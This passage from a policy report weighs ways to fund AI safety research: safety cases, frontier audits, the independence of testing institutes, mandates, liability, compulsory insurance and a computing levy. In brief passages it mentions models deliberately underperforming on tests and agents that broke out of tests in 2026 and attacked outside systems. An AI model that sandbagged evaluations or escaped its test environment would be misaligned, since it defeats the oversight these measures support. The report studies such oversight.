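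A developer might claim that its model could not help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, and cite as evidence that the model failed AISI's simulated network. To support the claim with that result, the developer must also show that the simulation is at least as easy as the networks a beginner would attack, that the model did not deliberately underperform, and that a beginner could not afford much more computing than the testers used. Setting out these steps lets testers see which ones need more evidence.

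In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared AI safety cases with those in older industries and found serious shortcomings in the AI ones. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and their argument is that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace systems are safe because of decisions engineers make during design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

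Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before building the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Developers would list the hazards, record what they did about each one, starting with the choice of training data, and name whoever accepts the remaining risk. At least one published AI template links claims directly to evidence, without an argument between them. Another framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it is unclear when a smaller fault in a model's goals starts to count as a hazard.

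Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents on AI safety cases, none of which had gone through formal peer review. They attribute this to the speed of the field. The list is only illustrative and includes two company policies that nobody would send to a journal, so the lack of review is less significant than it sounds. But AISI produced or helped to produce five of the documents, and governments may one day rely on methods like these to decide whether a model is safe to release. A public funder could pay experienced engineers from nuclear power and aviation to review them. This would be cheap and would take nobody away from AI safety research.

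The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand fairly well why a thicker wing spar is stronger, while nobody can predict as reliably how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's numerical methods may not carry over to AI. Careful decisions during development would therefore provide weaker evidence of safety than they do for an aircraft, and AI safety cases will have to depend more on tests of the finished model.

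### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

A safety case that covers development depends on records that only the company has, but most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits to check companies' claims about safety and security. Independent experts would interview staff and see training records, models' internal workings, computing budgets and notes of safety decisions. They would also examine models that the company uses only internally, which tests of public products cannot cover.

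The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors look mainly at a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third level or at the fourth, where auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

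Audits would also have to keep up with changes to the models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would combine occasional detailed reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a new release or a serious incident.

The proposal would have private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, do most of this work, because its authors don't think society should rely entirely on governments to have the skill and speed it requires. Some of its many authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from it. The argument about government capacity is still reasonable, given the American institute's small budget.

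Public money would add most to the research that the two highest levels need. An auditor might have to confirm how a company trained a model without learning the company's secrets, for example by having an AI system analyse the records and report only the answer. As with other testing methods, no single user has much reason to pay for developing this. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. For routine audits of a single company, fees from that company are a better source of funding than public money.

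### Access, staff and political pressure

Companies decide what the institutes may test. Brundage and colleagues report that access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A tester that wants early access to the next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. AISI has published unfavorable findings about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is some evidence of its independence, but outsiders can't see what it agreed to leave out. Testers' independence would be easier to judge if the terms were published in advance and were the same for every company.

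The institutes also depend on companies for staff. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and many of its technical staff have worked in industry. Their experience improves the tests, but the companies can hire them back. Brundage and colleagues suggest a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and an auditor, in either direction. A strict rule would make it very hard to recruit qualified people in such a small field.

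Political pressure has done more visible damage in the United States. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The next director resigned in July after about three months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November, officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

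The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out after the halt, so the ban was not complete, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese company's model. Even for Chinese models, some subjects seem to be off limits. Ro Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in them. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised CAISI's public comparisons of American and Chinese models in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again.

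A House committee has approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. The law would make it harder for a hostile administration to close CAISI, but would not require anyone to act on its results. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block them, and its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

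### Paying for a company's quality control

Some of AISI's work saves companies money. According to Transformer, OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. A company can fix these vulnerabilities before customers or attackers find them, and any frontier company could afford to hire private testers. If it would have hired them anyway, AISI's search replaced company spending, and the public gained only the independent report.

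AISI could measure how often this happens. Before each evaluation, the company would give a trusted third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knew about. If AISI then found 20 flaws and 14 were on the list, it would have added six new ones. The company couldn't later claim that it knew about those six all along.

The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. AISI found 14 of the company's 40 flaws, or 35 per cent. If it also found 35 per cent of all the flaws in the model, the total is

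20 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 57

The two lists together contain 46 different flaws, which leaves about 11 undiscovered. The estimate works only if the second search is independent of the first. If AISI used the company's own methods, or if both teams mostly found the easy flaws, the overlap would be too large and the model would look safer than it is.

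## Requiring companies to pay for safety research

There is a strong case for governments to make frontier companies pay for the missing research instead of spending public money on it. The companies create the risk and collect the revenue, so it seems unfair to make taxpayers pay to reduce that risk. They also have the models and computing power that outside researchers must ask for. Even a small obligation would raise a lot by the standards of public funding. One per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, at the rate of early 2026, is almost $180 million a year, or three-quarters of the $240 million that the main British and American safety programmes started with.

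A legal duty to pay for safety research would not necessarily produce the research that is missing, because companies would look for the cheapest way to comply. Researchers have used several economic models to study how companies would respond.

### What business customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the developer, bear the cost of such mistakes. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

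The developer still has a reason to invest, because it can charge more for a model that saves the agencies money, but it gets only part of the saving. Suppose extra training would cost £6 million and save ten agencies £1 million each. If bargaining gives the developer half of the savings, it would earn only £5 million from the training, so it doesn't do it, although the developer and the agencies together would have been £4 million better off. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer to do the training, but each one negotiates only its own fee.

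The agencies tend to make the opposite mistake of spending more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain comes from winning its rivals' customers.

Tsoy finds that minimum standards and fines raise investment in safety without public spending, but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but they need funding and can easily go to the wrong party. Suppose the agencies want 100 units of safety training, of which the developer provides 40 and they add 60. If a grant persuades the developer to provide 55, the agencies cut their own contribution to 45 and the total is still 100. A subsidy to the agencies would have worked better, unless the developer was already providing so much that the agencies had stopped contributing.

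The model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. It explains why companies spend heavily on fixing faults that customers notice, but it is little help in understanding research that no customer wants to buy.

### How a weak rule can lower total effort

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a badly placed standard can make a product less safe. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general AI system and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can improve its safety, and they share the revenue.

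The table uses their example, rescaled and with revenue split equally. Each point of safety brings in £1 million. Each party's cost, in millions of pounds, is the square of the number of points it adds, divided by 100, so adding 25 points costs £6.25 million.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | £18.75m | £18.75m |
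| Specialist must deliver at least 49 | 0 | 49 | 49 | £24.5m | £0.49m |
| Developer must reach 50, specialist must deliver 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | £25m | £25m |

With no rule, the finished product has 50 points of safety. A rule requiring the specialist to deliver at least 49 shifts all the safety work to the specialist, even though the product would already pass. The developer stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist must reach 49 regardless. The specialist accepts a tiny profit because the alternative is to abandon the product.

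Stronger standards for both the developer and the specialist double the total and leave both better off. The law makes it safe for each to rely on the other, which a promise alone would not do. Once the developer had added its 50 points, the specialist could add only 25 and raise its own profit to £31.25 million, leaving the developer with £12.5 million.

Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. It is therefore unclear from theory how often weak rules backfire. But the possibility is a good reason to place some of the duty on the developer, which is often the only party that can study an AI model's weights or change its training. A medical software firm can filter the AI model's answers, but it usually can't investigate why the model gave them.

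In both models, safety is a quantity that a regulator can measure. Nobody yet knows how to measure it for the most serious risks, and learning how is a large part of the research that needs funding.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

If a law makes a company use more computing power for safety, the company has less for something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the computing power should come from serving customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful.

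At the start, a company uses half of its computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. It is 18 months away from AI that outperforms top human experts. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but limits how much service customers may lose and does not let any stage of development slip by more than a year.

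For the scenario, Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe without intervention. This figure comes from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and is not an estimate of the real risk. A second version of the scenario starts from 25 per cent and leads to the same choice between customers and research.

Moving computing from customers to safety research reduces the service customers get now. Moving it from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time before each more dangerous model arrives, but it also delays better models and the day when capability research is finished and its computing can go to customers. Using Gan's figures, a unit of safety computing reduces risk by 25 per cent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

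Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much of the freed computing customers can use. If they can use all of it at once, they lose about two-thirds more in services when research is slowed than when computing is taken from them directly. If they can use none of it, they lose slightly less when research is slowed. The two losses are equal when customers' share of computing after the research ends is about 63.5 per cent.

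The law's effect also depends on how the company divides its computing today. Once capability research takes more than about 64 per cent, the company loses less by taking computing for safety from that research than from customers, however much customers can use later. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests the law would slow its capability research. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025 by one estimate, so the same law might affect the two companies differently.

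Timing has a large effect in the model because early knowledge protects against every later danger. A constant safety share of 14.8 per cent, paid for by customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the share begins at more than a third and then falls, customers lose the same amount of service overall and the chance drops to 51 per cent. When the chance of catastrophe is initially 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

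These reductions depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that raising safety computing from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth. If the true figure is close to zero, a computing rule would mostly waste chips.

### Computing shares and OpenAI's pledge

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government require companies to set aside one share of their computing power for outside customers and another for safety research, ideally published, and let them use the rest for capability research. Setting the customer share at 100 per cent would in effect pause frontier development.

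OpenAI voluntarily made a similar promise in July 2023. It pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the work to its Superalignment team, which it disbanded less than a year later. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had never delivered the promised computing power and had repeatedly refused requests for more.

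Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the pledge would have mattered less over time, because it applied to the computing power the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25 per cent of the total by 2027. A legal requirement would have to apply to current computing power, with regular reports and a penalty for falling short.

Governments have so far asked for less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set aside any computing power for safety research.

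A required share would also be hard to check. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 per cent of its research computing goes to safety, but based this on rough labels for one week's work. It manages its computing as a single pool and doesn't plan it by task. An inspector can count chips, and may be able to distinguish training a model from serving customers, but the same experiment can contribute to both safety and capability.

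Suppose a law required companies to spend 10 per cent on safety research, and a company spending 6 per cent relabelled product research worth another 3 per cent as safety. It could then comply by adding only 1 percentage point of new safety research. Three-quarters of the apparent increase would be work it was already doing, so a mandate, like a grant, can have low additionality.

### Liability

Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to fund research that prevents it. A new method that would reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one in a thousand is worth $500 million to society. But it is worth at most $100 million to a company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 billion, and less if the company expects to win in court.

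For smaller disasters, the main problem may be competition rather than the threat of bankruptcy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a $20 billion claim, about the most commercial insurers could cover, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep that much cash ready for an accident. Companies in a race worry more about falling behind next year than about an unlikely lawsuit.

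In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. This would give companies a stronger reason to study agents that break out of tests and attack outside systems, as several did in the summer of 2026.

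The effect of liability on research would depend heavily on what victims have to prove. In a negligence case, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry, so a company can protect itself by doing what its competitors do. Research that revealed a better safeguard could raise the standard and expose the whole industry to more claims. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it gains from any research that makes an accident less likely.

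### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make people less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. It can also make them more careful if the insurer inspects their work, charges more for bad practice and funds research into prevention. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance could make frontier AI companies more careful overall if the law were written well.

The model for this requirement is the American nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators realised that one careless company could ruin the industry's reputation. They set up an institute that inspects plants and does research. They also set up an insurer, owned by its policyholders, that now requires them to be members of the institute.

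Trout wants a similar law for the few leading AI developers. Each would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and could not use an insurance company that it owned. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer so much cover, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers provide joint cover if the developers did not.

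A single insurer has more reason to fund research than several competing ones. If one of several insurers pays to make a developer safer, a rival can offer that developer a lower price and take the benefit. A single insurer keeps any savings from reduced claims.

Premiums could raise a useful amount for research. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested premiums of 6 to 10 per cent for much smaller policies. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year. If five developers paid that and the mutual spent a tenth of the money on research, the research budget would be $100 million a year.

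But Trout does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. They would be more likely to fund tests for dangerous abilities and ways to control untrustworthy agents. Trout's industry would gain from a mandate, yet Trout still writes that public grants "remain essential" for exploratory research, whose benefits spread to everyone.

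Insurers also have a poor record with unforeseen dangers. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they had not priced in terrorism on that scale, and afterwards affordable cover for it largely disappeared. An AI insurer might therefore concentrate on threats already named in its policies. Trout suggests that the law also require it to search for new ones.

### Research that a mandate could and could not produce

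A mandate suits work that needs a lot of computing power or a company's private models and data. For example, it could require a company to run monitors on its agents or to use its own records to study harms that occur after release.

A mandate is much less useful for producing independent evidence, because doubling a developer's testing budget gives a hospital little more reason to trust the developer's own tests. The law can make the company pay an outside tester, but someone other than the company should then choose the tester and decide what it may publish.

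Requiring companies to pay for safety research is also a poor way to support shared basic theory. A company that must use 10 per cent of its computing for safety will choose projects close to its products, while much theory needs mathematicians and years of patience more than computing. If the law required five companies to work on the same theoretical problem, they might each do the same work in secret. Requiring them to publish would reduce this duplication, but it would not make a company choose the problems that matter most to its competitors or to the public.

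Research that might embarrass a company is the hardest to require. A regulator can order the company to publish what its researchers find, but it can't easily order them to look for something their managers would rather not know. The company could comply with a spending rule without ever running an experiment that might show that a widely used safeguard fails.

### A levy spent by a public body

Under a levy, companies would pay a small charge on their computing, and a public body would award the money for safety research without giving them a say over individual grants. The idea has some support in economics. Tsoy suggests that taxes on developers and the firms that use their models could help pay for a safety subsidy, and Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

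A 1 per cent charge on Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure would raise about twice the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Computing is also easier to measure than safety research, so companies could not avoid the charge by relabelling their experiments.

Companies that pay the levy might still cut their own safety budgets. If Anthropic paid $180 million and spent $60 million less on its own safety research, the levy would add at most $120 million. The government could prevent this by letting companies subtract their safety spending from the bill, but that would again tempt them to relabel product work as safety research.

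Trout gives another reason for caution. The American fund that compensates victims of oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. Such a fund does nothing to prevent spills without strict regulation. A research levy would be less harmful because it would not pay for the damage companies cause, but it should supplement liability and safety standards, not replace them.

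A body funded by the levy would also have more money whenever the industry grew, so it might be reluctant to support research that led to a slowdown. Parliament or Congress could avoid this by fixing the body's budget for several years and keeping any surplus from the levy. The law should also require companies to run approved experiments proposed by outside researchers on their private models.

The levy would have to start small. At the £200,000 a year assumed earlier for a safety researcher, $180 million would employ about 675 people, more than work in the whole technical field. Spending it all on staff in the first year would therefore mostly raise salaries. The public body could begin with a charge of 0.1 per cent, spend much of the early income on doctoral places and computing, and raise the rate as new researchers finished their training.
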